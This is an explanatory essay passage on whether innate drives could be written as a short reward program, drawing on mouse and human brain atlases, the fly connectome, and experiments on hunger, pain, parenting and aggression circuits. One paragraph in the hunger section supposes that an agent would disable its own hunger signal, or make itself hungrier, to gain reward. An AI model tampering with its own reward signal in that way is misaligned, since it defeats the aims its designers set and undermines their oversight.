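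Different behaviours do seem to share cell types in at least one part of the hypothalamus. Researchers who studied the paraventricular hypothalamus report in TheScienceBreaker's *How does the brain orchestrate survival* that different combinations of cell types encode different survival behaviours. If this is common, Marblestone's picture of one cell type for the spider flinch and another for the taste of salt is too simple, and nobody could derive a list of drives from a list of cell types.

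### Do the two mouse atlases agree?

A cluster is a group of cells that software found in a table of gene activity, and it may or may not be a natural kind of cell. Zeng, the senior author of the Yao atlas, writes in a review that cell types are "challenging to define, categorize and understand". One way to check the clusters is to see whether two teams find the same ones.

French, Suresh and Gillis (2025), in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, compared the Yao and Langlieb atlases, which each have more than 5,000 clusters. They paired a cluster from one atlas with a cluster from the other only if each was the other's closest match. They found 2,009 pairs, covering 38% of Yao and colleagues' clusters. Under stricter thresholds, only 612 pairs remained.

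Most of the difficulty is in telling similar clusters apart. French and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly every cluster had a counterpart that scored above 0.95 when the task was to pick out the cluster's cells from the whole brain, but the average fell to about 0.6 when the task was only to tell the best match from the runner-up. The two teams' published short lists of marker genes did even worse. Cells from the right cluster usually scored lower on that cluster's markers than cells from the closest wrong cluster did.

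The atlases matched particularly poorly in the hypothalamus. When French and colleagues compared the atlases with other mouse datasets, only 21% of hypothalamic cells fell into clusters that both atlases had found, compared with 71% in the cerebellum. This is a problem for the short-program debate because the hypothalamus is the region Byrnes's estimate covers. The match was much better in the brainstem, where several classes of midbrain and hindbrain neurons had more matches than the whole-brain average.

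The two atlases also agree closely about which regions have many clusters and which have few, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the claim that the steering regions are unusually diverse looks fairly secure. The total of about 5,000 clusters is less secure, and we should be cautious about any particular hypothalamic cluster.

A cluster may be unmatched because the software wrongly split one type into several, or because one team collected too few cells to detect a real type. Langlieb and colleagues had fewer cells from the hypothalamus than Yao and colleagues did. French and colleagues agree with John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, that every cluster is a hypothesis to test.

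The uncertainty extends to dopamine neurons, which matter a great deal for theories of reward. Yao and colleagues found 39 clusters of dopamine neurons in and around the main dopamine centres of the midbrain, and another 28 elsewhere. Langlieb and colleagues found 13 in total. For neurons that release acetylcholine, the Langlieb atlas has more clusters than the Yao atlas, 102 compared with 48. The teams seem to have used somewhat different criteria for what a neuron releases, which may explain part of these differences.

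The count also depends on where researchers stop splitting. *HypoMap* (Steuernagel, Lam and colleagues, 2022) merges 18 datasets from the mouse hypothalamus and groups the cells at seven levels of detail, from 2 clusters to 465. The human hypothalamus atlas has five levels, from 4 clusters to 452. Having more cells also usually allows finer splits. AgRP neurons, which help control appetite, form five clusters in the mouse atlas and only one in the human. Tadross and colleagues warn against concluding that these neurons are more complicated in mice, because they had 5,244 of them from mice and 373 from people.

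### Discrete types or variations on a theme?

Chen and Macosko call the types in the steering regions "highly discrete" and bespoke, but Yao and colleagues describe the same regions rather differently. They counted the genes whose activity differed between each pair of clusters within a region, and found fewer in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex, thalamus or cerebellum. They concluded that the lower part of the brain has more types, but that these are more closely related to each other. In the hypothalamus and extended amygdala, the subclasses also change gradually from front to back.

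The length of the program depends on how much the cell types have in common. Suppose twenty types of neuron all add up their inputs and fire above some threshold, and differ only in which hormone they respond to. A programmer could write one function and a table with twenty rows, whereas twenty unrelated types would need twenty functions. The combinations of transcription factors that Elkahlah and colleagues found in the fly suggest that development may work a bit like the table.

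But neurons with similar genes can have very different functions. For example, two neurons that differ by a single receptor may respond to different needs. Yao and colleagues' finding therefore makes a compact description of the cells more plausible, but it doesn't show that their effects on behaviour are equally compact. Testing that would require knowing what the neurons do, which the atlases don't record.

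### From clusters to lines of code

Many of the cell types in the steering regions have little to do with reward. Chen and Macosko include breathing and arousal among the steering subsystem's jobs. The Yao atlas has clusters from the vestibular nuclei, which help with balance, and from the nucleus that controls the facial muscles.

A cell type can also be very distinctive for reasons unrelated to reward. Yao and colleagues divided the cells of the whole brain into only 34 classes, and one of these consists almost entirely of one kind of hypothalamic neuron. These neurons make GnRH, a hormone that controls the release of reproductive hormones. They come from embryonic tissue that also forms the lining of the nose, which probably explains their unusual gene activity.

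Other types clearly affect what an animal wants. Chen and Macosko cite experiments on rodents in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or the feeling of needing air. But nobody has worked out what share of steering types contributes to reward, and a type may contribute to reward and something else.

We can still check whether Byrnes's estimate for the human hypothalamus is reasonable. If we take his few thousand lines as 3,000 and count each of the 413 human neuron clusters as a type, each type gets about seven lines. That seems conceivable for a neuron with a handful of inputs and outputs. If the human hypothalamus had 1,404 types, the number of clusters Yao and colleagues found in the mouse hypothalamus and extended amygdala, each would get only about two lines, which looks tight unless many types share code.

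For the reward function alone, an estimate needs three numbers:

lines = number of types × share that contributes to reward × lines per type

The atlases help estimate the first number. For the steering regions, it could be as low as the 232 subclasses in the last three rows of the table above, or as high as the 3,875 clusters. If the 38% that French and colleagues could match also applied to these regions, the number would be about 1,500. The other two numbers below are guesses, chosen only to show how much they matter.

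| | Short program | Middle | Long program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 232 | 1,500 | 3,875 |
| Share that contributes to reward | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Lines per type | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Total lines | about 23 | 1,500 | 38,750 |

The longest program is nearly 1,700 times the length of the shortest. The middle column happens to be close to Patel's thousand lines, but slightly different guesses would have put it at 500 or 5,000. Even if the two mouse atlases gave the same number of types, the other two guesses would still leave a hundredfold range.

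The number of lines per type is probably the hardest to estimate. It depends on what the programming language already provides, which is the interpreter problem again, and on how the types interact. If 1,000 types each sent signals to 20 others, and each link needed its own line, the links alone would take 20,000 lines. Simple wiring rules could reduce that number a lot. Chemical signals could increase it, because about 79% of the clusters in the Yao atlas use at least one gene for a neuropeptide, a messenger molecule that can act on any cell with the right receptor.

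All of these totals are far below a million lines, so the atlases are consistent with the view that innate drives take far less space than everything an adult has learned. We can't tell from them whether the true figure is closer to a thousand lines or thirty thousand.

### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

Researchers have made a complete map of connections, or connectome, for the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in Cell in September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes how the team made it. They cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off an extremely thin layer. The scanning took seven electron microscopes a year. Software assembled the images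 into a three-dimensional map, and specialists labelled the neurons.

The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) reports 166,691 neurons and 11,691 neuron types in the fly. Reiser Lab's *Male CNS* (2026), an online catalogue of the same data, listed 11,732 types in May 2026. The fly therefore has more than twice as many neuron types as the mouse has neuron clusters, with only about 14 neurons per type. The formula above would give the fly a much longer reward program than the mouse.

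More likely, the two counts measure different things. The fly researchers sorted neurons by shape and connections, while the mouse atlases sort them by gene activity. Neurons that use nearly the same genes may connect to different partners, so a wiring diagram of the mouse brain might well reveal many more than 5,000 types. If innate rules depend on precise wiring, as Marblestone argues, a count that includes connections is arguably more relevant, and we don't have one for the mouse.

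Male and female mice differ considerably in how they mate and fight, but they have nearly all the same brain cell types. Yao and colleagues found only 26 clusters of cells that came mostly from one sex, and five that were specific to one. Either a few types have large effects on behaviour, or the same types work differently because of their connections or the hormones that reach them. Comparing male and female cell types alone would not show which behaviours the differences affect.

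Even the fly's connectome, which maps about 170 million synapses, doesn't show what each cell type is for. Isabella Beckett, one of its lead authors, told UKRI that the findings are a "launch pad" for experiments on how genes shape the wiring differences that switch behaviour.

The map would be more useful to someone who already knew which neurons deliver reward. Marblestone points out that in the fly's learning centre, the mushroom body, particular dopamine signals train groups of neurons to predict food or harm. A researcher could trace the connections backwards from those dopamine neurons and list the cells that might influence the reward. But the wiring alone could not have shown that the dopamine neurons were teaching anything, and researchers had to experiment on living flies to learn that.

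## What experiments on hunger and social circuits show

Neuroscientists learn what a neuron does by switching it on or off, or by recording from it while the animal behaves. They have run many such experiments on hunger, so it is a good test of whether anyone can write a drive down as a rule.

### A first draft of the hunger rule

AgRP neurons sit in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus. They release agouti-related protein, which gives them their name, along with neuropeptide Y (NPY) and GABA, which inhibits other neurons. Fasting raises a mouse's blood levels of ghrelin, a hormone that excites AgRP neurons, and lowers its levels of leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that inhibits them. If researchers switch the neurons on, a well-fed mouse eats voraciously. If they destroy the neurons in an adult mouse, it stops eating and starves. The neighbouring POMC neurons have roughly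 the opposite effects.

AgRP neurons also affect more than eating. Ann Kennedy, a theoretical neuroscientist at Scripps Research, described two examples to Paul Middlebrooks in *Ann Kennedy explains the theoretical neuroscience of survival behaviors* (2025). Some of the arcuate neurons that release NPY send fibres to a region that regulates reproduction, where NPY lowers fertility and delays puberty. Others send fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay station in the brainstem, and suppress lasting pain. Both effects make sense for a starving animal. A nursing mouse loses about 30% of the calcium in its bones, so famine is a bad time to get pregnant, and a mouse that stayed in its nest licking a wound might die of hunger.

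Byrnes matched the inputs and outputs of these neurons to rules with a plausible evolutionary purpose, in a list he calls very incomplete. A sketch in the same spirit might look like this:

```
hunger = energy_deficit(leptin, ghrelin)
if hunger is high:
    seek food and eat more
    shut out lasting pain
    lower fertility
```

This is easy to read, and for nearly twenty years its first line was roughly the textbook account. In that account, AgRP neurons tracked hormones in the blood, so their activity should rise slowly as a mouse went without food and fall slowly as it ate.

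### Mice that had only seen the food

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded from AgRP neurons in awake mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they fire, and measured the light from the whole group through an optical fibre in the brain. An injection of ghrelin raised the signal by 71% within five minutes, as expected from textbook accounts. The team then fasted ten mice overnight and gave them a pellet of ordinary chow.

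The signal fell by 37%, and most of the fall happened within half a minute. On average, 96% of it came before the mouse took its first bite. The effect appeared on each mouse's first trial, so the mice had not needed any training. Other foods and other ways of presenting them gave different results:

| What the team presented | Change in AgRP activity, fasted mice | Change, well-fed mice |
|---|---|---|
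| Rubber stopper | +5% | – |
| Chow | −37% | −5% |
| Peanut butter | −54% | −24% |
| Peanut butter in a container the mouse couldn't open | −39% after two minutes | – |
| Hidden peanut butter, by smell only | −12% after one minute | – |

The smell of hidden peanut butter changed AgRP activity, but the activity returned to normal within eight minutes. It also recovered when the team took chow away after two minutes, though more than ten times as slowly as it had dropped.

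Chen and colleagues concluded that the neurons respond to the present shortage of energy minus what the food within reach is likely to supply. This would help a mouse stop searching once it has found something to eat. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) distinguishes a fast, brief drop in activity caused by sensing food from a slower, lasting drop that depends on calories. So the first drop seems to reflect a prediction, which signals from the gut then either confirm or fail to confirm.

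The first line of the rule now needs an extra term, the expected value of the food in reach. This term adds only a few words of pseudocode, but to compute it the brain has to tell peanut butter from a rubber stopper, rank it above chow, and detect when the lid is shut. *Dynamic GABAergic afferent modulation of AgRP neurons* (2016) traces part of the signal to inhibitory neurons in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, but this leaves open how those neurons detect that food is there.

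Some of that knowledge appears to be innate and some learned. The mice's AgRP neurons responded to chocolate the first time the mice encountered it. The response became faster with experience, its time constant falling from 40 seconds on the first trial to 17 on the fourth. Chen and colleagues suspect that circuits feeding into the AgRP neurons store a kind of food memory. If they do, the hunger rule calls a function that the genome only partly supplies, much as in Byrnes's account of thought assessors.

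### How hunger outlasts the hunger neurons

The recordings created a puzzle. If AgRP neurons go quiet when food appears, it isn't obvious how they make an animal eat it.

The same laboratory addressed this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016). The researchers made AgRP neurons sensitive to light and stimulated them for an hour in well-fed mice without food. They then switched the light off and provided food. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight, even the first time they went through the procedure. One minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. When food arrived half an hour after stimulation ended, the mice ate only modestly less.

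Longer stimulation made the mice eat more, up to a ceiling at about 30 minutes. The results fit the curve

Y = Y₀ + (P − Y₀)(1 − e⁻ᴷˣ)

where x is the length of stimulation, Y is the amount eaten, Y₀ is what an unstimulated mouse eats, P is the ceiling and K sets how fast the effect builds up. In other words, each extra minute closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. A programmer could get the same curve from one line that repeatedly moves a stored number part of the way towards a target, much like the learning rule for the rat and its sugar water. With this addition, the top of the sketch becomes:

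```
need   = energy_deficit(leptin, ghrelin, calories_in_gut)
signal = need - expected_value(food_in_reach)
drive  = drive + k * (signal - drive)
```

The signal drops as soon as the mouse finds food, but the drive takes much longer to fade, so the mouse goes on eating.

Thirst works differently. Stimulating a group of thirst neurons while water was available made mice lick 508 times on average, compared with 3 for controls, but an hour of stimulation before water was available had no effect on how much they drank later. A single function for all bodily needs would therefore need an extra setting. This may add little complexity, because a drive that tracks its signal exactly can be written as the same line of code with k set to 1.

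The lasting effect probably comes from NPY, a chemical messenger that stays active far longer than an ordinary transmitter (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*).

### Does hunger punish, or does it make food better?

A reward function has to specify whether a signal is positive or negative, as well as the conditions that trigger it. Two of the best-known sets of experiments on AgRP neurons seem to conflict about the sign.

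Betley and colleagues argued in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) that activity in hunger and thirst neurons is unpleasant. Mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons, which are hunger neurons, and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. They also avoided stimulation of their thirst neurons. On this view, a hungry animal learns which foods to seek because eating them brings relief. A later paper, *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, fits the idea that a drop in AgRP activity can cause learning.

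But Chen and colleagues confirmed an earlier report that mice would not learn to press a lever that stopped AgRP stimulation, as they should if hunger is unpleasant. The researchers then put well-fed mice in a box for three nights with food and two levers, one of which switched on their AgRP neurons for five seconds. In later tests the mice pressed that lever repeatedly, alternating between pressing and eating. They ate 1.5 grams in these sessions, compared with 0.39 grams when the lever was disconnected from the laser.

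Mice that had trained with food kept pressing even in a session without food, but those that had trained without it hardly pressed at all. The team inferred that AgRP activity is not rewarding in itself but increases the reward from food, and that mice remember the association. In another test that supports this, they offered mice two calorie-free gels, strawberry and orange, and found out which each mouse liked less. On four consecutive days, they stimulated the AgRP neurons for half an hour before giving the mouse that gel. By the end, the mice preferred it.

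*Obesity*, a 2021 review of the condition, calls the question still controversial and suggests that the effect depends on whether food is available. Timing may also matter. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have traditionally judged whether a neuron's activity is pleasant or unpleasant from how animals respond while it is firing, but their own gel test measured the effect of stimulation that had already ended. Hunger might be unpleasant while it lasts and also make the next meal taste better, in which case the reward function would need a separate line for each effect.

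An engineer writing a reward function would have to settle this. Suppose the code subtracts points for as long as an agent is hungry. The agent does best by never getting hungry, and it would disable its own hunger if it could. Now suppose the code multiplies the reward for eating by the level of hunger. An agent with plenty of food then has a reason to make itself hungrier, which is roughly what the mice with the lever did. Both versions would make an ordinary hungry animal eat, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it eat. Researchers still disagree about the sign of the reward for some of the most intensively studied neurons in the hypothalamus, which suggests that the rest of the reward function won't be quick to work out.

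### Three ways to ignore pain

The line about pain raises a similar problem. A well-fed mouse spends a long time tending a paw swollen by a formalin injection, while a starving mouse behaves as if the paw doesn't hurt. A programmer could produce this behaviour in several ways, and Kennedy's group compared them using a simple reinforcement learning agent with internal levels of pain and effort.

Of three ways hunger could act on the agent, only stopping the pain signal before it reached the decision-making part reproduced the behavior of the hungry mice. When hunger instead raised the amount of pain needed for a response, the agent waited another couple of seconds and then tended the wound anyway, because inflammatory pain persists. When hunger blocked the response or made it harder, the agent kept trying until an attempt succeeded. Betley's recordings are consistent with this result, since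 some parabrachial neurons stayed active throughout inflammatory pain in fed mice, and that activity was gone in food-restricted mice.

Kennedy told Middlebrooks that in two of the three designs, where her group changed the decision or blocked the response, the agent's internal pain rose higher before it acted. In the third, blocking the signal kept that pain low. An engineer who penalized the agent for pain would therefore give it quite different penalties for the same injury, depending on the design. All three designs would satisfy the instruction to raise pain tolerance in Byrnes's made-up rule for a starving animal. It took both a model and brain recordings to choose between them.

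According to Neuroscience News, Nitsan Goldstein, then a graduate student in Betley's laboratory, found that thirst and fear can also reduce lasting pain. NPY acting on one type of receptor in the parabrachial nucleus is a key part of the switch that does this. If several urgent needs use the same switch, a programmer can write it once, which seems to save some code.

### Messages that don't follow the wiring

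Neuropeptides such as NPY can act on several neurons at once, unlike the transmitters in most diagrams of the brain, which cross a synapse and act on one neighbour for a few milliseconds. *From identity to function* (Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, 2025) describes experiments that tracked the release of NPY from AgRP neurons, and of a satiety peptide from POMC neurons, in living mice. Each release was all-or-none, happened at a random time, and affected multiple neurons within about 100 micrometres. The two peptides pushed the level of the molecule cyclic AMP in opposite directions inside the same target neurons. When researchers directly lowered cyclic AMP in those neurons, the mice ate more and became obese.

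A complete wiring diagram would not show these messages, because the effect of NPY depends on which nearby cells have receptors for it. Kennedy says the brain has many weight matrices instead of one, because each signalling molecule creates its own pattern of connections among the same cells.

She also hopes this makes things simpler. Neurons have hundreds of types of receptor in the relevant family, but most of them raise or lower cyclic AMP or trigger one of a few other internal changes. Evolution can connect two groups of neurons by having one release a peptide and the other make its receptor, without guiding any fibre to a particular cell. The peptide is a bit like a global variable in software, which any part of a program can read. Global variables make programs shorter but harder to audit, because a reader who wants to know what a change will affect has to search the whole program.

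Changing one effect of hunger without changing the others is easier if each neuron sends its output to only one target. Chen and colleagues describe most AgRP neurons this way. In that case, the neurons that suppress pain would be separate from those that promote eating, and evolution could adjust them independently. But a later study, reported by Littleton and colleagues, traced 7,180 individual hypothalamic neurons and found that AgRP neurons and many others reached several targets, so a change to one of those neurons would affect all of its targets.

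### How much of the hypothalamus does hunger involve?

Even the list of inputs to the hunger rule keeps growing. Littleton and colleagues used a virus to mark every neuron that forms synapses on AgRP neurons, then read which genes those neurons use. They found 14 types, including a previously undescribed one that inhibits AgRP neurons and responds directly to liraglutide, a weight-loss drug. Another recent study found that AgRP activity follows a daily rhythm even apart from meals, because the brain's clock reaches these neurons through a relay in the dorsomedial hypothalamus. The rule therefore needs the time of day as an input.

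Leptin's effect on appetite also turned out to be more complicated. AgRP neurons increase eating within minutes, but POMC neurons do little to reduce it over such short periods. This suggested that other leptin-sensitive neurons suppress appetite quickly. Researchers sequenced RNA from cells in the arcuate nucleus and found a candidate, a group of inhibitory neurons marked by the gene *Bnc2*. Leptin activates these neurons, which also respond to the sight or smell of food and inhibit the AgRP neurons. A different team identified another leptin-responsive group, marked by the gene *Pnoc*, which contributes to overeating on a rich diet. Neither group was part of the standard account of hunger, even after decades of work on the arcuate nucleus.

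Hunger could still be readable. Fourteen inputs might take fourteen lines of code, and some of the newer findings are quite simple. One experiment that Littleton and colleagues review activated AgRP neurons and inhibited POMC neurons, separately and together. The effects on food intake were additive. Insulin sensitivity depended only on the AgRP neurons, and the production of new glucose only on the POMC neurons. A programmer could write each of these results as a separate line.

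The genetic evidence is less tidy. Tadross and colleagues compared their atlas of the human hypothalamus with genome-wide association studies, which look for DNA variants that are more common in people with a higher body mass index. Of the 452 cell types in the atlas, 291 showed unusually high activity in the genes that these studies point to. All 291 are types of neuron, so 70% of the atlas's 413 neuron types have some statistical link to body weight. These links came from 426 genes.

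One gene can be active in dozens of cell types but affect weight in only a few, and body weight also depends on sleep, temperature, growth and activity, all of which the hypothalamus influences. This result therefore doesn't imply 291 rules about eating. But it is evidence against hunger being a compact module with a clear boundary. The pathway through AgRP and POMC neurons also affects height and the timing of puberty, and the receptors for its peptides are spread fairly widely across the hypothalamus.

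Applying the mouse results to people adds more uncertainty, because some of the receptors on these neurons differ between the species. Human AgRP neurons make a lot of a receptor for angiotensin II, a hormone that helps control blood pressure and thirst, but mouse AgRP neurons don't. One type of human POMC neuron has receptors for both leptin and GLP-1, the gut hormone that drugs such as semaglutide imitate, while in mice these receptors are on separate POMC neurons.

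Mice can also do without parts of the circuit if they lose them early. Adult mice starve if they lose their AgRP neurons, but *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that destroying the same neurons in newborns has little effect on feeding. Removing the genes for both AgRP and NPY also makes no obvious difference until old age. The developing brain seems to develop another way to make the animal eat, but it doesn't fully replace the lost neurons. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons at birth were worse at learning where food was, though they performed normally in a water maze and in fear conditioning.

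The backup route affects how we measure length, because a listing of everything the genome supplies would have to include it. An engineer who only wanted an agent that gets hungry could leave it out and write a shorter program than evolution's.

### Parenting, company and fighting

Social drives look harder to write down, since their triggers are other animals. Some of the circuits nevertheless divide up neatly.

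Kohl, Babayan and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied how mice look after their young in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (2018). Neurons that make the peptide galanin in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, are active during parenting. The team sorted these neurons by where their fibres go and manipulated one pool at a time. Those that reach the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, promoted grooming of pups. Those that reach the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice more willing to climb a barrier to get to pups, but no better at caring for them. A third pool reduced contact with other adults, and a fourth appears to help regulate hormones.

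This circuit comes closest of those here to well-organised code, with one function for each part of the job. It also shows that reward may be only a small part of a drive, since the part that most resembles a reward, wanting to reach the pups, belongs to just one of the four pools. An engineer who extracted only the reward would have an agent that seeks out infants but has no innate skill at caring for them.

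The need for company looks more like hunger. Mice that have spent time alone interact more than usual when they meet another mouse. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues, also from Dulac's laboratory, found two groups of preoptic neurons behind this rebound. One group is active during isolation and drives the search for company. The other becomes active when the mice are reunited and signals that the need is satisfied. Touch was essential, since mice that could detect others but not touch them still behaved as if they were alone. One laboratory strain was also much more sensitive to isolation than another, as if the two strains shared a rule but had different numbers in it.

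Isolation sets off other rules besides the short, readable "seek company after isolation, and stop after enough touch." Kennedy told Middlebrooks about work by Moriel Zelikowsky, who found that long-term isolation makes mice produce more of a peptide called tachykinin 2 throughout the brain and body. These mice become anxious and aggressive. In a mouse that lives in a group, raising the peptide in one brain area can produce the anxiety alone, and raising it in another can produce the aggression alone. Blocking the increase makes an isolated mouse behave as if it had company. Kennedy calls this a contingency plan built into the genome. NPY goes out from a hub in the arcuate nucleus, but isolated mice make tachykinin 2 in many places, including the inhibitory neurons of the cortex, so someone who read only the hypothalamus would miss part of the plan.

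Aggression raises a different difficulty, because the rule may not be visible in any single cell. Stimulating neurons in a small part of the ventromedial hypothalamus can make a male mouse attack. But when Nair, Karigo and colleagues recorded many of these neurons at once for *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023), few of them were active specifically during attacks. The pattern appeared only across the whole population, where one combined measure of activity rose as an encounter escalated from sniffing to fighting and then stayed high.

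Mathematicians call this kind of system a line attractor. If x is the combined measure and u is the provocation arriving at each moment, its behaviour is roughly

dx/dt = −x/τ + u

where τ sets how slowly x fades. When τ is long, x works as a running total of recent provocation, and the system can rest at almost any point along a line from calm to furious. If τ were 100 seconds, for example, about a third of the aggression would remain 100 seconds after the intruder had left. Later work from the same laboratories found a similar pattern for sexual receptivity in female mice, one that came and went with their reproductive cycle.

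This mostly supports the short-program claim. One equation with one important constant describes the behaviour of a large group of neurons, and it is much the same equation as the one for the slowly changing drive in the hunger sketch, so a programmer could use one function for both. But researchers had to construct this readable description, because nobody could have found the equation by listing cell types or reading the neurons one at a time.

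### When experience changes the circuit

So far, these circuits look like fixed rules with changing inputs. Two experiments on aggression suggest that the rules themselves can change.

In *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex* (2017), Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues tracked neurons in the same part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. In socially experienced male mice, encounters with males and females activated largely different sets of neurons. In adult males with no social experience, the sets overlapped heavily, and they separated only as the mice gained experience. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate them, but investigating other mice without being able to mount or attack them was not. The sexual experience also led the males to attack other males a day later.

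Male mice that win fights on several days in a row become more aggressive. Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues found in *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (2020) that these wins strengthen the synapses where fibres from an area next to the amygdala meet the aggression neurons. Artificially strengthening these synapses increased the effect of repeated wins on aggression, and weakening them reduced it. About a quarter of the mice did not become more aggressive. These mice had less testosterone than the others, and their synapses did not strengthen. When given testosterone, they showed both changes.

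Defenders of the short-program view can reply, as they do about puberty, that the program is only updating a variable. This seems right about the fights, because "After each win, if testosterone is high enough, increase aggressiveness" is a single line that looks up one stored number.

The comparison to a variable works less well for the coding of sex. An inexperienced male has to learn to tell males from females, which takes more than changing an existing number. A programmer could still store the result in a variable, but the variable would contain a small trained classifier, and a reader would have to test the classifier to find out which animals it treats as female. If the classifier counts as a variable, the code can still be called short, but it is less readable.

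Kennedy told Middlebrooks that learning certainly happens below the cortex, but that animals tend to converge on the same behaviours and drives. In her account, the cellular details of the wiring differ between animals, but development and experience lead them to much the same result. If she is right, someone could describe the behaviours and drives that normal mice share without tracing how each mouse acquired them. This would be less reassuring to an engineer, because a machine that learned in an unusual environment might not converge on the same result.

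She also mentions mice that her Caltech colleagues bred to grow up without a cortex or hippocampus. The mice were more anxious and aggressive than normal and did not learn especially well, but they could groom, mate, fight and escape threats. This is fairly direct evidence that much of the innate program can run without the brain's largest learning structures. However, the mice still had an amygdala and a striatum, and the synapses that strengthened after fights carry signals from right beside the amygdala.

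## Models of how short innate rules could produce complex desires

Marblestone writes in Asterisk that he would almost certainly feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. In Byrnes's framework, much of that shame comes from the steering subsystem, which issues a negative reward. But the hypothalamus and brainstem have no neurons that stand for "scientist" or "respected colleague". The cortex learns those concepts during a person's life, and the genome doesn't specify which cells will represent them.

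Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes a person's knowledge as a vast set of unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". An entry's location hints at its meaning, since patterns in visual areas probably concern things the person sees. But location is too imprecise to explain social feelings. Hearing that Xiu thinks you are cute feels very different from hearing that Fang does, even though the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of data.

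The program could not be short if the genome had to describe every concept people care about. The short-program claim therefore depends on a few innate rules being able to connect to concepts that didn't exist when the rules evolved.

### Learning to predict a flinch

Byrnes's answer is the thought assessor, a learned circuit that predicts one particular innate signal. Marblestone explained it to Patel using spiders, roughly as follows:

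1. The superior colliculus detects something small, dark and fast moving towards the body. Innate circuits make the person flinch and send out a negative reward.
2. The flinch neurons also send a signal to a thought assessor, perhaps in the amygdala. This assessor receives input from a great many cortical neurons, a few of which happen to represent spiders.
3. After each flinch, the assessor strengthens its connections from neurons that were active a moment earlier. Over many flinches, the spider neurons become its most useful inputs.
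4. Later, someone says there is a spider on the person's back. The word activates the spider neurons, the assessor predicts a flinch, and the prediction itself sets off the innate reaction.

A simple version of step 3 uses nearly the same learning rule as the rat and its sugar water. If xᵢ is the activity of input i and wᵢ is the strength of its connection, the assessor's prediction p and its update are

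p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(f − p)xᵢ

where f is 1 if a flinch follows and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose α is 0.5 and a child first sees a spider next to a lamp. The connections from "spider" and "lamp" both rise from 0 to 0.5. The next day the child sees the lamp alone and doesn't flinch, so the lamp's connection drops to 0.25. Then a spider appears without the lamp, and the spider's connection rises to 0.75. The genome supplied the flinch and the learning rule, and the child's experience picked out the concept.

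If someone is daydreaming about a singer when the spider appears, this rule would link the flinch to the singer. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider before the assessor learns anything. He also suggests that the assessor stops learning, but keeps making predictions, while a person imagines or remembers things. Otherwise, every conversation about spiders when none were present would presumably weaken the fear. These two additions make the innate program longer, although many assessors could share them.

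The first step is much cruder than the word "spider" implies. Byrnes expects the innate detector to respond to simple patterns of blobs and movement, so that it reacts to centipedes and misses a venomous spider that sits still. He adds that it may also respond to some strange sight unrelated to spiders, and that evolution may have kept this response because the sight happened to signal danger.FOr a programmer, the circuit would be a readable line of code, but the label "spider detector" would be slightly inaccurate.

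### From spiders to friends and enemies

Byrnes has since tried to model social instincts with the same parts. He proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and human movement all switch on a single "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species) signal in the steering subsystem. A thought assessor learns to predict this signal, so the signal can also come on when the other person is far away.

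It is harder to explain how the steering subsystem could detect what another person feels. In Byrnes's model, an assessor learns to predict a person's own pleasure or displeasure from how the cortex represents bodily feelings. When the conspecific signal comes on, it briefly cuts the cortex off from the person's own body. The cortex's representation of feelings then changes to whatever best fits the current thought. If the thought is about Zoe and Zoe looks miserable, the assessor predicts displeasure, and because the conspecific signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat the displeasure as Zoe's.

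He calls the result the compassion/spite circuit. A rough version in code might be:

```
if thinking_of_a_person:
    feeling = predicted_pleasure(current_thought)
    reward  = friend_or_enemy * importance * feeling
```

`friend_or_enemy` is positive for friends and negative for enemies. `importance` is the jolt of bodily arousal on noticing the person, which Byrnes thinks reflects how much is at stake. If Zoe is a friend (+1), matters a lot (2) and seems unhappy (−0.5), the reward is −1. If she is an enemy, the same unhappiness gives a reward of +1.

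Byrnes argues that this circuit also makes people want admiration, with no extra code. It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. The rewards therefore mostly depend on how other people feel about you. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he separates the circuit's output into four streams:

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person isn't |
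|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval: you want them to like you | Sympathy: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer |

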